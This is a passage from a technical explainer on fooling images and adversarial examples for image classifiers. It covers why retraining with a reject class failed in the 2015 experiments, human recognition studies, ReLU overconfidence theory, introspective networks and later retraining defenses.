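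The comparison is loose, though. Ding and colleagues gave the eleventh class only as many training images as an ordinary class, and a reject class of ordinary size had not worked on ImageNet either. They also counted an image as fooling whenever the classifier put it in one of the other ten classes, at any confidence. That includes distorted pictures of frogs that the classifier still labeled frogs, which are arguably not mistakes. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.4% to 88.1%, whereas in 2015 it had not reduced accuracy.

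### Do fooling images look like anything to people?

Putting every evolved image in the reject class without checking it makes sense only if the images don't show the objects the network classifies them as. Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on people. If the description was wrong, some of the training labels were wrong.

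Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did test it. They showed people 48 of the CPPN images that had fooled AlexNet. Each image came with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images, and people had to guess which one the network had chosen. They guessed correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and favored the network's label for 45 of the 48 images. They still favored it, though less strongly, when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image labeled "bagel".

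The experimenters then made the task harder by showing all 48 labels at once. In one version they asked only "What is this?", without mentioning a machine. About nine in ten people still matched the network more often than chance. People even did better than chance with eight images of colored static, when asked to pick the image that best fit a label such as "robin".

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found weaker agreement between people and the network. The "nine in ten people" figure counts anyone who did slightly better than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network about once, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would appear to agree with the network. The average person in the 48-label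 task matched the network on about 10% of images, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images.

A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labeled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than they would by guessing. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that in many other cases people were using a color or a shape to rule out labels that didn't fit. They tested this with ten of the images by choosing alternatives that fit about as well as the network's label. One image is a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8%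 when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen "volcano" with over 99% confidence from a list of 1,000 classes that included all of these alternatives.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image represented a class. The 2015 searches had produced five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people to pick the most and least convincing. A second group then agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers made their own static images for AlexNet and a newer network, people's choices were no better than guesses overall, and were not significantly better than chance for any single image.

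The two teams disagree less about the images than their titles suggest. In his signed eLife review of the later paper, Firestone quotes Nguyen as accepting that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that their own findings also contradict the claim that every such image is completely uninterpretable. Zhou and Firestone still take the agreement between people and networks as evidence that both rely on some of the same visual features, while Dujmović and colleagues attribute it mostly to superficial clues and a few images that really do show the object.

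Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and being mistaken for it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list cannot express this difference, but a reject class lets it do so, at least in principle. On that reading, "none of these" is the right label for most of the CPPN images, including those whose intended class people can guess, but not for the chain-link fence.

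Wrong labels like this one can't explain why retraining failed on digits, because people found the digit images harder to interpret. With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on about 26% of the ImageNet images. On the MNIST images, they agreed only slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing when a CPPN had drawn the image, and no more often than that when the image consisted of static. The reject label was therefore more accurate on digits than on photographs, even though retraining failed on digits and seemed to work on photographs.

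Neither team reports showing people any images from the searches against retrained networks. Retraining could, in principle, make the search produce recognizable images. If only a recognizable 3 could have made network 15 label an image a 3 with high confidence, that confidence would have been correct and the retraining would have succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues printed ten images for each of the fifteen networks and called them fooling images throughout, but this was their own judgment.

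## Why do new fooling images appear after the old ones are learned?

A classifier gives a label to every possible image, and almost all possible images look nothing like its training data. Each round of retraining adds only a few thousand examples, so the next search finds fooling images that those examples didn't cover. The number of possible images doesn't explain why the network is so confident about the fooling ones, or why retraining seemed to work on photographs.

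### Discriminative and generative models

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to their use of discriminative models. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label *y* given an image *x*. It only has to separate the classes, which it does by dividing the space of all images into regions. Nothing in its training limits the size of a region. The region for "starfish" may be much larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so an image deep inside it, far from any boundary, can get high confidence without resembling a starfish.

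The evolved images fit this account. Many of them repeat one feature of the target class many times, such as the buttons of a remote control. When the team removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it, even though real photographs rarely contain so many. Different runs also produced quite different patterns for the same class, so a network retrained to reject one pattern may still accept the others.

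A generative model learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of images and labels, which can be used to calculate $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest discounting a classifier's confidence when $p(x)$ is low. Adding a reject class doesn't provide $p(x)$, because the retrained network still learns only $p(y \mid x)$, with one more label. The team couldn't test their idea because the generative models of 2014 couldn't handle images as complex as ImageNet's.

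*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) comes close to a direct test. Softmax divides by a total, which in the earlier three-class example was 64.7 for the cat photograph and only 0.05 for the static. Ordinary training gives this total no particular meaning, but the paper's method, JEM, trains it to measure how probable the image is.

The researchers then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until a network's confidence in "car" exceeded 90%. The resulting images still looked like noise when the network was an ordinary classifier, but contained visible parts of cars when it was JEM. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation predicts this difference, although the test covers one class and relies on judging the pictures by eye. The search raised only the confidence in "car" and ignored $p(x)$, so the improvement came from generative training itself rather than from discounting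 improbable images.

JEM's $p(x)$ was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than an ordinary classifier's confidence. The researchers trained JEM on CIFAR-10 photographs and used pictures of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN as the unfamiliar images. JEM's $p(x)$ ranked a random CIFAR-10 photograph above a random house number 67% of the time, while the ordinary classifier's confidence did so 93% of the time.

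Other generative models can rate unfamiliar images as likelier than the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several types on CIFAR-10 and found that all of them gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the training photographs. For one model the gap was about 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits in total, so it rated a typical house-number image roughly $2^{3300}$ times likelier than a typical test photograph.

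Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest a reason. The likeliest single point can be very unlike a typical sample. If a program draws 784 numbers from a standard bell curve, the likeliest outcome is all zeros, but real draws almost always lie about 28 units away from that point. A better test therefore checks whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, and rejects images whose likelihood is too high or too low. This test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

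Generative training also fails to stop some attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a generative model that mislabeled only 0.88% of MNIST digits but 97.5% of adversarial examples. More recent generative classifiers seem to do better on unusual photographs, though *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) says running them takes an impractical amount of computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that one type, built on diffusion models, did unusually well on sketches while two other generative types did not. It attributes the advantage to training on noisy images rather than to the generative objective. Nguyen and colleagues are probably right about why discriminative models allow so many fooling images, but knowing $p(x)$ prevents them less reliably than they hoped.

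### How much space could the added images cover?

Suppose that each fooling image in the reject class protected a whole ball of similar images around it, and that this ball had 0.9 times the radius of the region that needs protection. In two dimensions it would cover 81% of the region, and in three dimensions 73%. Volume grows with the radius raised to the number of dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784 of them, one per pixel:

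$$\frac{\text{volume protected}}{\text{volume of the region}} = 0.9^{784} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-36}.$$

The balls around the 19,000 fooling images in the last MNIST training set would cover at most about $2.5 \times 10^{-32}$ of the region, even if none overlapped. For one ball to cover half the region, its radius would have to be 99.9% of the region's. Retraining can therefore protect the region only if the network generalizes, by learning some property that unseen fooling images share with the ones it has seen.

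For ImageNet photographs, which have 196,608 numbers each, the same calculation gives about $10^{-8996}$. If coverage decided the outcome, retraining should have worked less well on photographs than on digits. It worked far better, probably because the network learned something common to CPPN images.

The calculation counts every combination of pixel values, but a CPPN search can reach only a small fraction of them. The small CPPN described earlier has five adjustable numbers, and in five dimensions a ball with 0.9 of the region's radius covers 59% of the region. Evolved CPPNs have more adjustable numbers, but the family of images they can produce is still much easier to learn than the set of all images.

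An estimate in *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) also suggests that a network fails in too many places for anyone to list. Fort looked for a single change that could be added to many images at once and make the network assign each one a different chosen class. This worked on every image in batches of up to about 160. If a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the chosen class for one image, it has a 1 in $1000^{100}$ chance of doing so for 100 images. For such a change to exist, each image would need something like $10^{300}$ regions of wrong labels around it. Starting from random noise instead of photographs gave similar results. The estimate assumes that the regions are scattered independently around each image, so the exact number means little. Fort's networks also had no reject class.

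Goodfellow and colleagues argue instead that mistakes fill broad areas, not countless tiny pockets, and that an attacker reaches these areas by moving in the right direction. If so, a single training example might correct a large area, and the count of regions would make the task look harder than it is.

Direction also helps explain why random examples protect so poorly. Take a class whose score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction helps, the score rises by

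$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92,$$

which multiplies the odds of that class by about 50 if the other scores stay the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.14. A network can therefore train on thousands of noise images without meeting the combination that an attacker would choose. This is probably why Goodfellow and colleagues could still fool the network they had trained on noise. Evolution can also reach such a combination, though more slowly.

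### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The digit network in the 2015 experiment was one of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of some class far from their data, in almost every direction. Let $f_1, \dots, f_K$ be the scores for *K* classes. For almost any input *x* and any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a multiplier $\alpha > 0$ and a class *k* such that

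$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

In other words, multiplying every pixel by a large enough number brings confidence as close to 100% as desired. The theorem assumes that, within each linear region defined below, no two classes have scores that respond identically to every pixel. The proof goes as follows:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, every score is a linear function of the pixels. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of these linear regions, each with flat sides and no dents.
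2. Follow a straight line outward by increasing $\alpha$. Because the regions have no dents, the line can't leave one and come back to it. There are finitely many, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, every score rises or falls at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate overtakes the others, and its lead keeps growing.
4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

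As an example, a network has one input, *x*, and two classes. The score for "cat" is always 2, and the score for "dog" is $4 \times \max(0, x - 1)$. In this example, the real cats lie near *x* = 0.5 and the real dogs near *x* = 2, and the network gives each of them 88.1% confidence. At *x* = 4, where there are no animals, the scores are 2 and 12, and the confidence in "dog" is 99.995%. To the left of the cats, both scores are flat, so confidence stays at 88.1% however far *x* moves. This is the kind of tie that the theorem excludes.

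Now suppose a search finds the fooling input *x* = 4 and a developer retrains with it in a reject class. Two retrained networks, A and B, keep the old scores for cat and dog. Network A's reject score is $8 \times \max(0, x - 2)$, while network B's is the same up to *x* = 4 and then stays at 16.

| Input *x* | Dog score | Reject score in A | Reject score in B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
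| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Dog, 86.7% | Dog, 86.7% |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 16 | Reject, 98.2% | Reject, 98.2% |
| 6 | 20 | 32 | 16 | Reject, over 99.99% | Dog, 98.2% |
| 10 | 36 | 64 | 16 | Reject, over 99.99% | Dog, over 99.99% |

Both networks have learned the old fooling input, and no training example up to *x* = 4 could be used to distinguish them. A new search for fooling inputs would fail against A and succeed against B. The theorem holds for both because it guarantees that some class wins with high confidence far from the training data but doesn't specify which, and the high confidence is harmless if the reject class wins.

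Hein and colleagues say that a reject option won't help, but the method they cite lets a classifier withhold a decision rather than training it on an extra class. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues considered the extra class in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019). They point out that it could be the predicted class in every region that extends to infinity, though they can't guarantee that training will achieve this. In a two-dimensional test, they surrounded two clusters of real data with examples of the reject class, and the network also rejected points much farther out. When they used a generator to produce the surrounding examples, it left parts of the border empty. They expect covering the border to be harder still in more dimensions, where the fooling images from a retraining loop are even less likely to surround the real data.

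Measurements on real networks show both outcomes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) describes a digit network trained with an extra class of 300,000 assorted images. With its threshold set to accept 95% of real digits, the network rejected every noise image that had been multiplied by 10,000, but accepted as digits 99.9% of those that had instead been moved a long way in random directions.

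On CIFAR-10, the same method missed an average of 20% of the brightened noise over five runs, with an error bar of 20 points. Those figures fit one run that missed all of the noise and four that missed none. The class that scores highest far from the training data can therefore depend on chance in training. Rashid and colleagues also designed an extra class that provably scores highest there, but a retraining loop with an ordinary reject class has no such guarantee.

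The limited range of pixel values also protects real images. If no valid input in the example could exceed 4.5, network B would have no dangerous inputs left. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images because of this limit, but they also tested how much the limit helps. They brightened noise until a network without a reject class reached 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. On MNIST the median brightness multiplier was only 1.5, and 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. On three sets of color images the share was at least 99.8%.

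A network can also be fooled when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalization keeps scores bounded and so prevents the far-away effect, yet Gupta and colleagues easily fooled ViT-B/16, which uses it. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which base their scores on distance from stored points, do lose confidence far from their data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple RBF network made no errors on random noise, but they couldn't train deeper versions to classify well. The theorem identifies a real weakness of ReLU networks, but it doesn't prove that the retraining loop must fail.

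### Weaknesses that networks share

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether images evolved to fool one network would fool another. Some of the second networks were twins, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Others had a different design. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives these results, with the twin figures averaged over both directions:

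| Images evolved on | Tested on | Same label from both | Same label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Twin | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Twin | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | Not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | AlexNet | 20.7% | Not reported |

Random guessing would match about 10% of the time on MNIST and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks share some weaknesses. Other weaknesses are specific to one network. Even when the two networks agreed on the label, the one that had guided the search was more confident on 96.6% of the ImageNet images and 92.2% of the MNIST images.

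Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks share mistakes because they all partly resemble the same simple linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear one both mislabeled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When an RBF network and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

Newer networks still respond to images in ways that other viewers don't share. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so heavily that other viewers struggle to recognize them, while one chosen network still labels all of them correctly. CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of images and captions, recognized only 24% of the most altered CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet ones. It recognized 61% of ImageNet images with random noise of the same strength, so general damage to the pictures doesn't explain the gap.

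If most weaknesses were private to one network, averaging several networks should remove them, because an image would have to fool all of them. The three-network average in 2015 was harder to fool, but it could still be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve digit-recognition networks, and adversarial examples aimed at the whole group still caused errors 91.1% of the time. Fort found that larger groups reduced the number of images whose classification one change could alter, but didn't stop the attack. These attacks may exploit weaknesses that the networks share, or combine several private ones in one image.

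If each round of retraining started from new random weights, some images in the reject class exploited weaknesses specific to an earlier network, and the new network had others that no earlier search could have found. That would help explain why the MNIST medians rose and fell from round to round without a lasting decline. Training examples can more plausibly remove weaknesses that the networks share, since those are likely to reappear in the next network.

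One way to check this would be to train twin networks in every round and test each one on the other's fooling images. If retraining removes weaknesses the twins share, fewer images should transfer between them in later rounds, even if each new search still finds images that fool its own network. Nguyen and colleagues report transfer only between networks that had not been retrained. A second check would be to keep training the same network instead of starting from scratch, so that the new examples correct weaknesses it still has.

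## Under what conditions could the loop run out of fooling images?

Eight years before the 2015 experiment, *Learning Generative Models via Discriminative Approaches* (Tu, 2007) described almost the same loop as a way to learn what real images look like. Tu trained a classifier on real pictures, gradually "invented" negative examples, and retrained the classifier to tell the two apart. Under ideal conditions, the negatives look more and more like real pictures until the classifier gives high scores only to images that should get them, but the 2015 experiment was some way from those conditions.

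### The update rule

Suppose the real pictures are handwritten 3s. The first negatives come from a simple starting distribution, such as random noise. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate the real 3s from the current negatives.
2. Multiply each image's probability of being drawn as a negative by the classifier's odds that the image is real. If the classifier gives an image a 75% chance of being real, the odds are 3 to 1, so the image becomes three times as likely (before rescaling).
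3. Draw new negatives from the new distribution and repeat.

Let $p^+$ be the distribution of real images, $p_t$ the distribution of negatives after round *t*, and $q_t(+\mid x)$ the classifier's probability that image *x* is real. The rule, which Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017) restate in *Introspective Generative Modeling*, is

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, r_t(x)\, p_{t-1}(x), \qquad r_t(x) = \frac{q_t(+\mid x)}{q_t(-\mid x)},$$

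where $Z_t$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

The KL divergence of the negatives from the real data is zero only when the two distributions match. Taking logarithms in the update rule and averaging over real images shows how much one round reduces it:

$$KL(p^+ \| p_{t-1}) - KL(p^+ \| p_t) = E_{p^+}[\log r_t(x)] - \log Z_t.$$

Suppose the classifier can only sort images into groups, and can't tell apart the images within a group. If it trains on equal numbers of real images and negatives, its best possible odds for a group *g* are $P^+(g)/P_{t-1}(g)$, the group's share of the real images divided by its share of the negatives. Multiplying by these odds gives each group exactly its share of the real data. The shares already sum to one, so $Z_t = 1$ and $\log Z_t = 0$. The reduction is therefore

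$$\sum_g P^+(g) \log \frac{P^+(g)}{P_{t-1}(g)}.$$

The amount the gap shrinks in each round is a KL divergence between the two sets of group shares, which is never negative. So the gap can't grow, and it shrinks whenever the classifier finds a difference between the groups. A classifier that could tell all the images apart would close the gap in one round.

The argument depends on the odds being accurate. If a classifier assigns far too high odds to some negatives, $\log Z_t$ can exceed the average log odds on real images, in which case the gap grows.

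### Two rounds on three images

Suppose only three images are possible: a neat 3, a messy 3 and a patch of static. In round 1, the classifier can only distinguish the neat image from the other two. The neat 3 makes up 75% of the real data and 25% of the negatives, so its odds are 3. The other two together make up 25% of the real data and 75% of the negatives, so their odds are 1/3.

In round 2, a new classifier can only detect static. Digits make up all of the real data and 83.3% of the negatives, so the odds that a digit comes from the real data are 1.2, while the odds for static are zero.

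| | Neat 3 | Messy 3 | Static | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 75% | 25% | 0% | – |
| Starting negatives | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.824 |
| After round 1 | 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 0.275 |
| After round 2 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.092 |

The share of neat 3s overshoots in round 2, but the divergence still falls. A third round with the neatness classifier would bring the negatives to 75% and 25%, an exact match.

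By then every negative is a 3, so a search can still find high-scoring images but not fooling ones. The next classifier would train on good 3s labeled as negatives. *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (Jin, Lazarow and Tu, 2017) warns that adding negatives this realistic might make a classifier less accurate, and suggests using validation data to decide when to stop. The 2015 loop labeled its images automatically, so it would have had the same problem if they had ever become convincing.

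### How far was the 2015 experiment from these conditions?

The argument holds only if the odds are accurate in every round and the classifiers together can detect every difference that matters. If no classifier in the example could detect static, static would stay at 16.7% of the negatives no matter how many rounds followed. The 2015 digit network was small and may have been unable to detect some differences that matter.

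A bigger difference is that Tu's negatives depend on the classifiers from all earlier rounds, while the 2015 search used only the newest one. Suppose a perfect first classifier makes the negatives match the real data. The next classifier can't separate them, so it gives every image odds of 1. Tu's rule multiplies the distribution of negatives by these odds, which leaves it unchanged. But in a new search that started from noise and used only this classifier, noise would score as well as a real digit. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping old fooling images in the training set, but Tu's argument doesn't cover their version.

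The loop must also draw negatives in proportion to $p_t$. The 2015 search instead kept the top scorer for each class, along with some early, simple patterns. In the example, a search that kept only the top scorer after round 1 would return the neat 3 every time, and the next classifier would never train on static.

All the 2015 images also came from CPPNs. Tu's rule can't produce an image that had no chance of appearing at the start, because zero times any odds is zero. If CPPN searches can't reach convincing photographs, the negatives can never match the real data. The loop could still end with a classifier that rejects everything a CPPN search can reach, which may be close to what happened on ImageNet.

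Finally, the loop needs enough samples to estimate the odds, though a shortage of samples alone probably doesn't explain the 2015 failure. The 2015 team added 1,000 training images per round on digits, far too few to cover the image space by volume. But Jin and colleagues added only 200 per round on the same digits, and their negatives came to look like digits.

The size of the reject class wouldn't matter for an ideal classifier, because doubling the number of negatives halves all the odds and $Z_t$ cancels the change. On ImageNet the size mattered a great deal, which suggests that the network was far from ideal.

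### Introspective networks

Tu's classifiers used boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, on hand-designed features. Lazarow and colleagues replaced these classifiers with convolutional networks, the same broad type as LeNet and AlexNet, and produced negatives by gradient ascent on the pixels. These methods are called introspective networks.

To learn a texture such as brick, they started with one real picture and 200 images of noise as negatives, then added 200 new negatives per round. Each search began from the previous round's negatives and stopped once the classifier gave the image a more than 50% chance of being real, whereas the 2015 search kept pushing confidence toward 100%. Training also favored the newest negatives, so that the network learned from its latest mistakes.

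About 70 rounds gave good results. To make a new picture, Lazarow and colleagues passed noise through each round's network in order, and a complete model had 60 to 200 networks. The brick pictures had straight lines of mortar, and models trained on faces and house numbers also produced recognizable images. A version with a single network did worse, as expected from the theory.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which is higher when images are varied and easy for a separate classifier to label. The single-network version scored 1.95 and the sequence of networks 3.04, against 11.95 for real photographs. Their own method, which limits how sharply the classifier's score can change between similar images, scored 4.62 with one network and 5.58 with five. The negatives improved but still scored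 far below real photographs.

The digit experiment by Jin and colleagues is the closest to the 2015 experiment. It used a single network that kept learning, and separate negatives for each digit ("not a 3") instead of one reject class. The negatives gradually changed from noise into images resembling digits, which never happened in the 2015 searches.

With ten yes-or-no classifiers, training on self-generated negatives cut the error rate on real digits from 0.87% to 0.78%. With random noise as the negatives, the error rate was 0.89%, so the benefit came from what the negatives looked like. On CIFAR-10, the benefit depended less on their appearance. In the version with a single softmax network and no data augmentation, self-generated negatives cut the error rate from 12.38% to 11.46%, and noise alone gave almost half of that improvement.

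Jin and colleagues also tried a one-step gradient attack on 10,000 test digits. It produced 5,111 adversarial examples that fooled the ordinary network and 2,679 that fooled the introspective network. That is a real improvement, but a one-step attack is fairly weak, and the researchers don't report a separate search for fooling images. Negatives that look like digits show only that one search, from one kind of starting noise, no longer finds static, and a different search still might find it.

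### Training against the highest-scoring images

Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, ran the loop in much smaller rounds. An energy-based model assigns each image an energy, a number that should be low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. In each round, Yin and colleagues took unrelated photographs, used gradient ascent to raise the classifier's score for them, labeled the results as negatives, and updated the classifier once. They ran 172,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, increasing the gradient ascent from 0 to 25 steps as training went on.

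This search keeps high scorers and doesn't sample in proportion to $p_t$, but it has a theorem of its own. Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's probability that *x* is real, and let $\alpha$ be its highest value on any image. A perfect search turns every negative into an image that scores $\alpha$, so the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$E_{p^+}[\log D(x)] + \log(1-\alpha) \;\le\; \log \alpha + \log(1-\alpha) \;\le\; -\log 4.$$

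The first inequality holds because no real image can score above $\alpha$, and the second because $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is at most 1/4. The classifier reaches the limit only if $\alpha$ is 1/2 and every real image scores 1/2, in which case no image can score higher than a real one.

The top-scoring images are therefore enough, provided the search always finds the highest-scoring image possible. The 2015 search fell far short of that. The theorem also allows ties, so a classifier that outputs one half for every image reaches the same limit, although it would be useless as a detector.

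Yin and colleagues tested the effect of an incomplete search in two dimensions, with the real data clustered in the center of a square. Training removed the false peaks in the classifier's score when the searches started from points spread over the whole square. When the searches all started in one corner, peaks elsewhere survived because no search reached them. A loop that searches only with CPPNs has the same weakness.

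The method also failed on photographs of faces, even though the classifier separated real images from negatives with 100% accuracy after a few hundred updates. The negatives had no facial features. The researchers think the classifier relied on a few low-level clues that gave the search no useful direction. They fixed this by penalizing the classifier for being too sensitive to small changes in an image. The low confidence on ImageNet in 2015 could have a similar cause, since evolution also depends on finding small improvements.

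The CIFAR-10 model remained a fairly good detector under attack. It ranked a CIFAR-10 photograph above a house number 93.0% of the time, and 81.6% of the time after an attacker had altered the house numbers to raise their scores. For JEM, which had generated its own negatives from noise, the figure fell from 89.3% to 7.3%. Yin and colleagues credit their result to starting from varied, real images. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) also found that a wider search seemed to help. Their model's estimate of an image's probability ranked unaltered house numbers correctly 91% of the time, compared with 67% for JEM's estimate.

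The protection weakens when the attacker can make larger changes. Yin and colleagues tested a model trained on faces, using ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images. Small attacks made almost no difference, but when the attacker could change the photographs about 14 times as much, correct rankings fell to about 4%. Some of the altered photographs may have started to look like faces, because the researchers made faces from such photographs with changes of up to a similar size. But when they ran the search for too long, the pictures became oversaturated, so raising the score further apparently made them less realistic.

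Work from 2026 has extended the method more than the theory. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the method with an attack-resistant classifier and trained the resulting model on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) trained a model on negatives from its own sampler and reached an FID of 3.82 at the same resolution. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model of similar size, scored 9.62 without guidance.

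Self-generated negatives can become very realistic, even for ImageNet. But Lee, Gladstone and Du acknowledge that their sampler runs for too few steps to match the model's distribution exactly, so the sampling condition is met only approximately. Their search also works on a compressed version of each image, with 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608, so it cannot find many possible fooling images.

### What happens to the discriminator in a GAN?

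A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the same alternation, but in small steps. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training alternates small updates to the two networks, normally without restarting either from scratch, so the generator is always adapting to a slightly changed discriminator.

For a fixed generator with image distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is

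$$D(x) = \frac{p^+(x)}{p^+(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

If the generator learns to match the real data exactly, this formula equals one half on every real or generated image, so the discriminator can only guess which is which. On images that neither source produces, both terms are zero and the formula is undefined. As Yin and colleagues point out, this makes the discriminator a poor detector of unfamiliar images. A perfect generator never makes static, so training to that point does not limit the score the discriminator can give it.

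Lee, Xu and colleagues tested a discriminator trained on photographs of faces with WGAN-GP, a GAN variant whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. They used gradient ascent to search for images that it scored highly. The discriminator classified the resulting images as real, but they didn't look like faces. The same search on an introspective network with the same architecture and training photographs produced images that did look like faces. The introspective network had already been trained against images found by searching for ones that it scored highly, as in the test, while the discriminator had been trained against its generator's images.

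## Did later defenses built on retraining or a reject class do better?

How well retraining worked depended on the attack. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier against four attacks, one at a time. Retraining cut one attack's success rate from 82% to 13%, while another's stayed at 99%. All four attacks produce adversarial examples, so each altered photograph kept its original label and the classifier needed no reject class.

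The attack that retraining nearly stopped uses a generator to turn random noise into a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that makes the classifier mislabel almost any photograph it is added to. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack take many steps and use the classifier's weights to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

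For each attack, Thakur and colleagues added 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 original training photographs, retrained the classifier and attacked it again:

| Attack | Success before retraining | Old kind of altered image mislabeled after retraining | Success of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 82% | 8.91% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.82% | 9.76% | 44.72% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.87% | 99% |
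| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 9.20% | 99% |

The third column uses test images made to fool the original classifier. The retrained classifiers also mislabeled about 8% of unaltered photographs, so the altered images had become almost as easy for them as ordinary ones.

Thakur and colleagues attribute the results in the last column to access to the weights. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner used the retrained classifier's weights at every step, while FGSM used them for only one step. The paper doesn't make clear whether the generator trained again on the new classifier or kept producing patterns suited to the old one. A single pattern that appears in every altered image is also fairly easy to learn. Even with only 9,000 altered images in the training set, the generator's success rate fell to 26%.

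The two 99% figures are weaker evidence against retraining than they seem, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can change an image as much as they need to and so nearly always succeed. Retraining might have partly succeeded by making larger changes necessary, but Thakur and colleagues don't report how large the changes were.

They conclude that retraining defends networks easily, because real attackers rarely have continuous access to the weights. This is too optimistic, since the 2015 evolutionary search fooled every retrained digit network using only the classifier's output confidences.

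The same three researchers also wrote *AdvFoolGen*, the paper that put distorted photographs in an eleventh class for retraining. The success rate of Ding and colleagues' generator fell from between 68.5% and 78.4% before retraining to between 27.3% and 58.1% afterward, a real but limited improvement.

Ding and colleagues present their generator as more persistent than the standard attacks, partly because DeepFool succeeded only 9.87% of the time after retraining. In the other paper, DeepFool succeeded 99% of the time. The 9.87% is exactly the share of old DeepFool images that the retrained classifier mislabeled, and the numbers for the other three attacks likewise match the third column of the table. Ding and colleagues therefore seem to have tested the standard attacks with old images and their own generator with newer ones. The classifier with an eleventh class had also done well on generated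 images like those it had trained on.

Even the generator's success rate after retraining may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the images seem to come from different stages of a generator trained against the original classifier, not the retrained one. More rounds of retraining might not have helped much, because adding images from more stages lowered accuracy on the generated images and on ordinary photographs.

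### A reject class for adversarial examples

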